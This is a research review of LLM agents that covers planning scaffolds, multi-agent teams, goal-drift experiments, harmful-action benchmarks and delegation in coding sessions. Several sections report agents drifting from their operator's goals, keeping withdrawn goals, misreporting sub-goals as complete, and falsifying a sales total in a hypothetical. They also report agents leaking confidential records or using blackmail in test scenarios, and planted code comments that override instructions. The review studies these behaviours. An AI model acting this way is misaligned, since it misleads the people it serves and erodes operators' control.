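In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that models fail without planning but complete with it. They ran five models without a separate plan on 381 WebArena tasks, five times each, and kept the 158 tasks on which all 25 attempts failed. They then added a planner that used the goal and a screenshot to write a single plan, as a numbered list of sub-goals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode or a short narrative.

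Planning agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once, while agents without planning had solved none. Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with all 45 successes, but some may have come from repeated attempts. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail 25 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. The planning agents together made nearly 200 attempts per task, which would give them a 98 per cent chance of solving such a task at least once. Without a fresh set of plan-free runs, we can't tell how many of the 45 successes came from the extra attempts.

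The best single combination gives a more sober picture. With GPT-4.1 mini as planner and Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor, numbered lists led to at least one success on 10.7 per cent of tasks. On those tasks, 47 per cent of runs succeeded, so the overall success rate was about 5 per cent. But that 47 per cent is also the best evidence that the plans did something. Rare luck would usually produce one success in five runs, and these tasks averaged more than two. (The executor's settings removed most of the randomness from its actions, which may account for some of the consistency.)

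The best format for a plan depended on which model carried it out. Qwen 2.5-VL solved the most tasks with checklists, while GPT-4.1 mini tended to do well with narratives. These differences were often only a handful of tasks, so they are a poor basis for choosing a format.

The study also compared fixed plans with a single agent that wrote a new plan at every step. The replanning agents were less consistent, and according to their logs they looped, lost track of progress and marked sub-goals as complete too early. But they solved more tasks at least once in two of the three comparisons with fixed numbered lists. Multiplying the two measures gives overall success, which was slightly higher with replanning for Gemini (3.7 per cent against 3.0) and Qwen (2.8 against 2.1) and tied for GPT-4.1 mini. Fixing the plan can prevent useful revisions as well as harmful ones.

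### Dividing the work among several agents

A scaffold can also give sub-goals to separate agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and test. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the software combined their answers. A centralised team had a lead agent, a decentralised team debated, and a hybrid team did some of both. Every design had the same tools and the same total number of steps, so a team that used steps for messages had fewer left for the task.

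The changes in this table are percentages of the single agent's score. A rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, or about 28 percentage points, therefore appears as +80.8 per cent.

| Type of task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
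| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Crafting items in a Minecraft-style game | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Judging from the logs, finance and crafting probably came out so differently because the finance work split more easily into independent parts. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. To make a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. A team divided this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. The lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs only added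 messages. The shop's faulty report is more like the wall because, although comparing thirty-one days of totals would divide well, the correction depends on the finding and the rerun depends on the correction.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results and concluded that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Their averages fit this only loosely. Decentralised teams beat the single agent on the office tasks, where it succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and no team did much better than the single agent on the command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34 per cent of the time. The model explained a little over a third of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to. It was more useful for ranking designs, and correctly predicted the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases.

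Some of the smaller differences deserve little weight. Each combination covered only 20 SWE-bench tasks, so the hybrid team's 2.1 per cent loss comes to about two runs out of 160. The teams and single agents also had matched budgets, so a company that gives its team several times a single agent's budget could see better results.

### Plans that break the rules of the task

Success rates don't show whether an agent's plan was valid. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) uses 50 tasks, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. The tasks are built on a formal model that lists when each action is possible and what it changes, much as STRIPS did. The language models saw only a plain English description, while software checked every action against the formal model. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

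In 1,200 of the 1,800 runs, the model had to write a complete plan before any step was carried out. GPT-4o, prompted to think step by step, did best, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5 per cent). In the other 600 runs, the model acted one step at a time and could inspect the situation at any point. GPT-4o again did best, at 40 per cent.

Acting step by step should have been no harder than planning in advance, because an agent could read the whole description in four calls, write a complete plan and carry it out within its budget. But agents mostly began acting and then tried something impossible, such as picking up a block with another on top of it, which ended the run. They checked the current state before only 7 per cent of actions, but that can't fully explain the failures, because the models that planned in advance couldn't check it at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect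 that agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. If so, the gap in results is indirect evidence for planning before acting. Ending the run after one impossible action limits how far this evidence applies, since a coding agent usually gets an error message and can try again.

One prompt tested decomposition directly by requiring four to ten sub-goals before the detailed plan. Average success across the four models was 45 per cent with this prompt, slightly below the 47.5 per cent with a general request to think step by step but above the 35 per cent with neither. The benefit varied by model, with GPT-4o rising from 57.5 to 75 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite falling slightly. With 40 tasks and one run of each, none of these differences was statistically significant after correction. A more elaborate method that searched over partial plans used about 22 times as many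 tokens as a plain request and lowered success for three of the four models.

The agents did worst on the tasks with no solution, which they recognised as impossible in 32 of 360 runs (8.9 per cent). They called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 runs. The models rarely declared a task impossible even though these prompts explained how to do so, unlike Li and colleagues' prompts, which left no option of giving up.

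Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible explanation. They put 1,040 planning questions to openly available models with up to 27 billion parameters and looked for patterns in which model got which questions right. A single "planning ability" fitted the answers less well than two abilities that a model needs at the same time. In their formula, the probability of a right answer is

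*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, the model is right 28.5 per cent of the time, and perfecting the first part would raise this only to 30.

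The first ability is judging whether a single action is possible and what it would change. It improved in larger models and with longer reasoning. The second is working out what can be reached at all and what every route to the goal must pass through, and it stayed roughly the same. A model that is weak at the second will have trouble recognising an impossible task. It will also have trouble choosing sub-goals, because a condition that every solution must meet is about the safest sub-goal to choose. Keeping notes in files, as many scaffolds encourage, didn't improve on plain reasoning in seven of the eight models where the researchers could test it.

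To check their interpretation, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable situations, and its accuracy on questions about reachability rose from 57 to 70 per cent. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, mostly because the programs were wrong. The complete list made no real difference on questions about what every route must pass through, so the second ability may be more than one ability.

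### What a checker does to 100 results

If agents plan badly and seldom give up, a final check could catch some of their failures. Zhang and colleagues tested one alongside their plans. After each run, the same model that had done the work decided whether the task was complete. It read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61 per cent) and 16 of 92 right ones (17 per cent). This falls well short of the nine-in-ten reliability assumed in the run-length calculation.

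Suppose that 60 of 100 results are right and that the user receives everything the checker doesn't reject. The checker rejects 60 × 16/92 ≈ 10 of the right results and 40 × 83/137 ≈ 24 of the wrong ones. The user receives the remaining 66, of which 50, or 76 per cent, are right. Without the checker, she would receive all 100, of which 60 per cent are right.

The same error rates look quite different for a better or worse agent:

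| Right before checking | Right, delivered | Wrong, delivered | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld | Share of delivered results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 33 | 24 | 7 | 36 | 58% |
| 60 of 100 | 50 | 16 | 10 | 24 | 76% |
| 90 of 100 | 74 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 95% |

When an agent is right 90 times in 100, the checker blocks more right results than wrong ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong result does at least 2.6 times as much harm as holding back a right one. When the agent is right 60 times in 100, the checker is worth using even if a wrong result does only half as much harm as holding back a right one. A shop owner might accept a day's delay to avoid filing a false sales report, but not to avoid a typing error in a newsletter. The checker's error rates would probably change with a stronger model, and they changed with the task. In a small trial on airline bookings,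 it withheld 7 of 17 right results. At that rate, it would block about as many right results as wrong ones in a batch of 100 with 60 right.

The checker cost less than a cent per run, but it never increases the number of correct results. It runs after the agent finishes, when it may be too late to stop a refund or a cancelled order. In this experiment, the agent did not retry after a rejection.

### Why the studies disagree

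Whether plans were enforced explains some of the disagreement, but the clearest conflict is between two experiments that did not enforce them. Handwritten plans raised the scores of Zhang and colleagues' agents by about 7 points, while Oota and colleagues' agents gained almost nothing from plans they wrote themselves. The most likely reason is that a person who knows the shop can add information the model lacks. A model that writes its own plan gains only the thinking it did while writing, and a step-by-step loop already gives it chances to do that thinking.

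The type of task matters at least as much. Separate agents suit separate lines of research, but not a chain of dependent steps. Enforcement helped most in ALFWorld, a small world in which an agent can go wrong by forgetting to look in the next cupboard, so exploring systematically can help a lot. On Mind2Web, success stayed below 15 per cent whatever the plan. Oota and colleagues point out that its tasks also require picking the right element of a page at every step, which a plan doesn't help with.

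The benefit of planning doesn't consistently rise or fall with model strength. Zhang and colleagues left a fifth model, MiniMax, out of their main comparison because it never succeeded without a plan. In 27 pairs of runs, it failed every time, whether given the real plan or the shuffled words. Gemma was weak too, but improved greatly when software made it follow its plan. Among the older models, GPT-4o made better use of sub-goals than the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Perhaps planning helps only models that are good enough to carry out a plan but weak enough to need one. Combining a plan with other scaffolding can also lower the success rate. Zhang and colleagues' full scaffold, with a plan, memory, repair, tool rules and a checker, succeeded in 36 per cent of runs, compared with 38 per cent for the bare agent, at more than five times the cost.

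All the models in these experiments are weaker than today's best. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.0 models because they don't reason at length before answering, whereas reasoning models already do part of what the prompts were meant to add. Zambrano and colleagues used small or older models. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The models in the 2026 studies by Oota, Zhang and Huang are newer, but most are small or inexpensive. Builders have been removing planning components from their scaffolds as models improve, which suggests that the average benefit of planning scaffolds is shrinking.

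The benefit of enforced plans may not disappear entirely. Oota and colleagues' models reasoned before acting, and the benefit was largest on the longest tasks. But their agents could take at most 24 actions per attempt, and Zambrano and colleagues' agents could take at most 30, while one request to a coding agent such as Codex can lead to hundreds. The experiments therefore provide the least evidence about long runs, where a plan would have the most time to help or to go out of date.

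## Controlled experiments on whose goals agents pursue

During a long run, an agent can lose its goal as well as its plan. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says goal drift is hard to detect because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. The shop agent might add $3,500 to October's total to satisfy an impatient owner, then change September's to make the trend look sensible, and by the end of the week be choosing totals to please the owner.

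Some researchers study drift by assigning an agent a goal and then putting pressure on it. Others assign no task and record what the agent does. Either way, the goal it ends up pursuing could come from the prompt, from the model's training or from earlier events in the run. (Of the four sources of objectives described earlier, the user's request and the designer's instructions both reach the model through the prompt, and checkers play almost no part in these experiments.)

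### A fund manager with two goals

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each three-month step, the agent received a budget and growth forecasts, looked up emissions, and bought or sold shares. The fastest-growing companies were also the heaviest polluters, so no purchase served both goals.

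In some runs, the agent received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal, such as a pension fund's complaint that green investing was costing retired people money. None of these messages contained an instruction to change goals. In other runs, the system prompt set an instrumental goal to pursue first. The agent had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its polluting shares. It had to check the fund's size and notice for itself when the first phase was over.

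Arike and colleagues compared each run with an undisturbed baseline run. Their first score measures drift through action:

φ<sub>baseline</sub> − φ<sub>run</sub>

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into shares that fit its goal. If the baseline agent invested 80 per cent of its money this way and the agent under pressure invested 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. The second score measures drift through inaction, meaning a failure to sell:

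ψ<sub>run</sub> − ψ<sub>baseline</sub>

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong companies. An agent that ends with 45 per cent of its portfolio in polluters, against 5 per cent in the baseline, scores 0.4.

Both scores count a negative difference as zero, so random variation alone produces a positive average. If half the runs were 0.1 above the baseline and half were 0.1 below, the average score would be 0.05. Random variation could therefore explain the small scores, but many scores were large.

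| Model | Told to maximise profits, under pressure to cut emissions (short prompt) | Told to switch to cutting emissions after a period of pursuing profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | Invested correctly in all 240 runs; slight failure to sell in the hardest ones |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Mostly invested correctly, but increasingly failed to sell |
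| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 steps |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks like one of the worst models in the middle column but is clearly the best in the last column. The prompts probably explain much of this. The short prompt used for the middle column contained only the instruction to maximise profits, and a manager given that instruction might reasonably give some weight to a stakeholder's letter about polluted groundwater. A longer version, which added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely, nearly eliminated drift under pressure. All the switching runs used similarly explicit instructions. The baseline runs also used the longer prompt, so the scores in the middle column reflect both the pressure and the change in wording.

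Scores also depended on which goal the agents were given. With the short prompt, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models preferred the environmental goal or the environmental messages were more persuasive. They found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which companies train models to value.

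*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives better evidence that training plays a part. Its experiments gave coding agents a constraint in the system prompt and put arguments against it in the comments of their code. Agents readily dropped constraints that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. Violations tended to increase over time. The pattern held for three models and three pairs of values, although the causal analysis was limited. The results also suggest that an attacker who can add comments to a project could invent a security problem to make the agent abandon its operator's instructions.

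### What makes an agent keep the wrong goal

In the switching runs, an instrumental goal persisted after it had served its purpose. At the end of runs that combined switching with pressure, Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini usually did, so its failure to sell some shares was not just an oversight. This resembles Castelfranchi's case of a means that turns into an end, but it matters a great deal whether the goal had become part of the model or was only present in the text of the run.

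In the first of three tests, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so the distance between the instructions and the decision explains little of the drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports a compatible result from a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how full the context window was.

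In the second test, the researchers kept the user messages from the first phase but replaced everything the agent had written or done with a meaningless sentence. Agents drifted more when the record contained more of these sentences. Arike and colleagues conclude that models copy the pattern of their own earlier replies, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' addition task made more errors after seeing errors. They call the evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations with drift in the original runs weren't statistically significant. However, an agent that copies the meaningless sentence buys nothing, which the score counts as drift, so the test shows that models imitate the record but not that they adopt a rival goal from it.

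In the third test, two models each continued from the other's record of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record. Sonnet made some wrong investment decisions after GPT-4o mini's first phase, but none after its own. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance, and the two models still differed greatly whichever record they continued. The record seems to influence the goal a model pursues, but training affects how strongly.

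### Taking over another agent's work

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models. They told agents to maximise profits, with an explicit prompt and thirty steps of environmental pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted again, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no drift or almost none.

The researchers then had each of the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, starting from step thirty. The goal in the system prompt was still to maximise profits. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally moved further towards green investments. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All the models continued the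 same run, so a different run might have produced a different ranking.

These results depend on a new measure. At each step, the drift score is

0.5 − 0.5 × (*R* − *W*) / *T*

where *R* is the money in the right shares, *W* is the money in the wrong ones and *T* is the total available. A score of 0 means full adherence and 1 means complete drift. Suppose a new agent takes over $90 million of green shares and puts its first $10 million into the most profitable companies. If it sells nothing, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (10 − 90)/100 = 0.9, even though every purchase was right.

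When the inherited record included a 32-step environmental phase, most models put new money into profitable shares but kept the old green ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero within ten steps. In a similar run without a handover, Qwen3-235B correctly identified its goal and named two shares it could sell, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". That is closer to excessive caution than to a change of goal. In other runs the goal did change. The same model praised a green holding for "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability", although its instructions were to ignore everything but profit.

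The wording of the instructions caused some of the agents' failures. Menon and colleagues had added a sentence telling agents that the budget included existing investments, which they could sell. Without that sentence, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully after a handover, and most other models did about the same as they had with it or slightly worse.

Agent scaffolds routinely hand work from one model to another. A cheap model may do the early work and a stronger one take over when the first gets stuck. If the second model receives the whole conversation, it receives many examples of the first model's behaviour that appear to be its own, so replacing the model isn't enough to correct the agent's behaviour. In the shop example, the stronger model might inherit twenty replies in which the weaker one adjusted totals to keep the owner happy.

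A safer handover would probably include the owner's original request, the current script, the till data and a short list of completed work, but leave out the first agent's reasoning. LangChain's "fork" mode passes on the lead agent's conversation, so it could pass on drift too. Neither trading study tested a shortened handover. *The Horizon Gap* lists shortening as a separate cause of drift, because compressing a record can silently remove text that was keeping the agent to its goal.

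Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring what enters an agent's context, writing explicit system prompts and testing agents on long simulated runs before deployment. They found that a simpler test, which puts one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the user's first message, is a poor substitute for the long runs. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user.

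### When the operator changes the goal

Another experiment by Menon and colleagues bears directly on autonomy. They had an agent pursue profit for fifteen steps, then edited the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. They left the rest of the conversation unchanged and sent no message about the edit.

The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had "been doing the complete opposite of my mandate".

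This experiment shows that editing the prompt doesn't always redirect an agent. The shop agent had seemed to fail Omicini's conditions for full autonomy because an operator could redirect it that way. But the models that didn't change course after the edit were still following their operator's earlier instruction, not a goal of their own. The operator had withdrawn that instruction, but it remained in the record of the models' earlier actions. An operator who deleted that record would probably regain control.

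Resisting drift isn't always good, either. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the system prompt told the agent to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Critically ill patients had a one-in-five chance of dying at each step, and the agent received messages urging it to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the share of patient pairs whose order broke the system prompt's rule. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule, and most returned to it after taking over from GPT-4o mini, so they scored well for obeying an instruction that many people would want them to refuse.

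### Harm that nobody asked for

The emergency room agent had an explicit instruction to do something objectionable. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, looked for harmful conduct without one. They define an agent as a function *f* that takes a scenario *s*, consisting of a situation, a request and a set of tools, and returns an action. *A* is the set of all possible actions and *A*₊ the set of ethical ones. Control is lost whenever

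*f*(*s*) ∈ *A* \ *A*₊

that is, whenever the action isn't ethical. They then divide such actions into three categories:

| Category | Scenario | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious, or any scenario if someone has compromised the agent | Any |
| Malfunction | Benign | Normal but unreliable |
| Misalignment | Benign | Normal and reliable |

The formula for losing control also covers an agent that helps a criminal exactly as requested, even though the criminal controls the agent. Misalignment is what remains after excluding malicious input and unreliable agents. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the agent's internal preferences or hidden objectives, but the definition mentions neither, so a careless agent with no rival goal would also meet it.

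The scenarios were also designed to tempt agents into harmful actions. Chen and colleagues started with a motive, such as avoiding oversight or taking shortcuts, and a harmful action. Language models then wrote a situation containing facts that might lead an agent to take that action, along with at least one acceptable alternative. In one example, an agent summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital while a doctor and a nurse complain about delays. It has a tool for writing summaries and another for uploading files to an external service. The harmful choice is to send confidential records outside the hospital to speed things up. Nobody asks the agent to do this, but the designers supplied the pressure and the opportunity. People who checked 60 scenarios agreed with the automatic check 80 per cent of the time on whether a scenario was benign.

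Across 1,396 scenarios, 21 models took the harmful action 20.9 per cent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 10.7 per cent, and the small Qwen3 1.7B had the highest, 25.6 per cent. The scenarios were the same for every model, so training must account for much of the difference, though weak models sometimes avoided harm only because they failed to do anything.

The types of harm suggest poor judgement more than a hidden agenda. Models disclosed sensitive data in 41.5 per cent of the scenarios designed to tempt them to do so, but used blackmail in only 0.3 per cent. Harm was more common in scenarios built around shortcuts (26.0 per cent) than in those built around resisting shutdown (15.8 per cent). Chen and colleagues manually reviewed 20 harmful runs. In 16, the agent recognised the competing values and put efficiency or convenience first. In two, it misunderstood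 its permissions, and in the other two it kept choosing a risky tool that the task didn't need. Under the paper's definitions, those last four runs look more like malfunction than misalignment.

The prompt also affected how often GPT-4.1 took the harmful action. Across 400 scenarios, it did so 25.75 per cent of the time when the prompt described the model as risk-tolerant and 17 per cent when the prompt described it as risk-averse. When asked only to judge whether the action was ethical, the model approved of it in 3.25 per cent of cases, so it could usually recognise the problem when it wasn't the one acting.

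Adding a request to behave responsibly lowered the share of harmful runs from 20 to 17 per cent. It prevented harm in about 8 per cent of scenarios but coincided with new harm in another 5 per cent. Some of those changes may be random, because the models' replies vary between runs. Chen and colleagues didn't report how many scenarios would change if they repeated the original prompt. A separate safety classifier flagged one of the roughly 80 harmful runs.

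The average rate is also a poor guide to ordinary work, because a tenth of the scenarios produced about 37 per cent of all the harmful actions, and 41.3 per cent of scenarios produced none from any model.

### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no assigned task, which might seem to make their own goals easier to see. The study ran six models three times each in a modified ReAct loop, with ten cycles per run. When an agent finished a reply, the software called it again with its previous messages and a note it had written to itself. The agent could only store memories and send messages to a human operator.

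Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents set up a project and worked through it, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and some wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
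| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 run shows how far an agent can decompose a goal that no user gave it. The agent chose to build a knowledge base and began with ant colonies, which find short routes by following scent trails. By the fifth cycle it had designed a search algorithm that adds a repellent scent to mark bad routes. It analysed a small example mathematically, planned an experiment and wrote the program. It could not run it, so in the last cycle it traced the code by hand and found four bugs.

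The agent chose ants as its topic, but its instructions required it to choose something. According to its system prompt, the agent has "no external task and can do what you want", but it is also designed for "continuous exploration", all activity must originate from it, and "you must proactively choose what to explore". These instructions set a task and leave the topic open, which in Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms is a very open delegation. The agent can't decline the task, because the loop calls it again whatever it writes.

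The prompt may also have encouraged the self-examination. It tells the agent that it exists in cycles, that its memories persist and that an operator hosts the system. An agent that follows the instruction to explore has no web access or files, so it can explore only its general knowledge, its memories, the operator and this description of itself.

The operator's answers shaped some runs too. One Gemini agent asked about its purpose and learned that the experiment was meant to show "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. It then chose emergence as its first topic. A Claude Opus agent moved from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator challenged one of its arguments. The three models that wrote to the operator most often, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Gemini, were also the three that never started a project. With only six models, this may be a coincidence.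 An agent's interest in its own nature could equally have led it to ask questions.

The differences between models are better evidence of training. If the choice of model made no difference, the chance of all six runs with OpenAI's models being among the seven project runs would be about 1 in 2,650. This calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't quite, because Szeider used settings that allowed little randomness and three runs of one model may be close to repeats. Grok 4 still produced all three patterns, although it and GPT-5 had the least randomness. The models also had different limits on reply length. Even so, training is the most plausible reason why the same invitation produced software designs from GPT-5 and philosophy from Claude Opus.

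Szeider also had each model continue the other models' finished records and rate its own subjective experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). Grok 4 averaged 1.0 after its own records and 9.3 after Claude Sonnet 4's. The ratings are poor evidence about experience, but they show how much an inherited record can change a model's account of itself.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. This is mildly reassuring, though the agents had few ways to try.

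### Agents that write their own tasks

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, made choosing a goal part of the agent's loop. Before doing any work, the agent writes a task for itself between two markers, and the software extracts it. If the user has supplied a task, the agent may refine, change or replace it. The agent can read and write files, including a memory that persists between runs. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the results are observations without success rates.

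The agent chose modest tasks when it was allowed to replace the user's, although that permission sounds like a large step towards motivational autonomy. Left alone for several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to the model's training data.

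The agent chose tasks because it was prompted to, and much of its apparent curiosity also came from the prompt. It didn't explore its files unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and when it did, it often got stuck rereading the same ones. The behaviour that arose during the run itself was mainly repetition. If the agent forgot to record that it had finished a task, it was likely to choose the same task again. When a user asked for more novelty, its next choice improved, but it didn't save the advice and soon went back to choosing as it had before.

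Some builders also have agents look for work while their users are away. In one open-source design, a timer calls the agent every few minutes with a fixed prompt that sends it to a written procedure. A planner then scores possible jobs:

score = 0.3 × breadth + 0.2 × depth + 0.3 × usefulness + 0.2 × novelty

A job scores high on breadth if it fills gaps in the agent's skills, and high on depth if it improves skills the agent uses often. The software calculates both scores from records of earlier runs, while the model estimates usefulness and novelty.

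Suppose the shop agent is choosing between two jobs overnight, with invented ratings out of ten. Learning to read supplier invoices gets 8 for breadth, 1 for depth, 7 for usefulness and 4 for novelty, a score of 5.5. Improving the sales-report script gets 2, 9, 8 and 2, a score of 5.2, so the agent spends the night on invoices. If the designers had swapped the weights for breadth and depth, the scores would be 4.8 and 5.9, and it would have worked on the script. In the morning the owner would find work that nobody had requested, and could easily credit the agent with an interest in invoices. The preference for filling gaps came from a number in the designers' formula. (The design can later adjust its weights according to which skills prove useful, but the designers wrote that rule too.)

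### A control that separates prompt, training and run

The trading experiments varied all three possible sources of a goal. Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt while leaving the record in place, replaced the record while leaving the prompt in place, and gave the same prompt and record to different models. The task-free experiments mostly compared models, or observed a single one. They could borrow the other two manipulations:

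| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Result that would identify the source |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt: remove "explore" and the description of cycles, and let the agent stop | Model, tools and empty memory | If most agents now stop, the prompt was producing the activity |
| The model: use versions from before and after one stage of training | Prompt, tools, settings and empty memory | If philosophy appears only after that stage, training produced the interest |
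| The record: swap the messages and memories of two runs after five cycles | Model, prompt and tools | If each agent takes up the other's project, the goal was in the record |

The most important control condition is a prompt that allows the agent to stop. It should state that no activity is required, that ending the run carries no penalty, and how to end it. A second version could keep the original length and tone but replace "explore" with another verb, such as "tidy" or "rest". If agents told to "tidy" spend their cycles reorganising their memories, they are following the prompt's instruction.

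The operator would have to send the same prepared replies in every run, or send none. Each condition would also need many more than three runs, because a model that starts projects only half the time would still start them in all three runs one time in eight. The same comparison would help with agents posting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where observers rarely see the prompts.

A further test, which Szeider's agents never faced, would show how firmly an agent holds a goal it has chosen. Halfway through a project, the software could offer the agent an unrelated task or a chance to stop, leaving its memory of the project intact. If the agent returned to the project without being told to, that would be better evidence of motivational autonomy than ten cycles of work on ants.

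## Measurements of agents in everyday use

In an experiment, the researcher sets the agent's task and decides when the run ends. In ordinary work, the user does both and can step in at any point. Companies that run coding agents keep records of millions of such sessions, from which they can count how many decisions people leave to the agent, how long they let it run and how often they interrupt it. These measures concern executive autonomy, the freedom to choose means. Many people looked instead for signs that agents have goals of their own on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where the posts seemed to come from agents that nobody was directing.

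### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four turns. In each turn, the user writes a prompt and Claude works until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic had a model list every meaningful decision in each session. The model sorted these into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

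That is roughly the division of labour one would expect from open delegation, but the percentages depend on how the model counts decisions. The shop owner's request about the October report contains one planning decision. Suppose the agent then decides to compare the report with the tills and to stop when the totals match. The owner has made only one of the three planning decisions, even though the other two depend on hers. The agent's decision about when to stop also matters more than its share suggests, since a faulty script can still produce matching totals.

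When a user and an agent share a decision, it is hard to say which of them made it. In an earlier study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the user picks one of three options, the classifier presumably records a planning decision by the user, even though Claude wrote all three.

Anthropic also counted Claude's actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and found an average of about ten per prompt. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. Users chose how much to delegate, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of task on which they let Claude plan.

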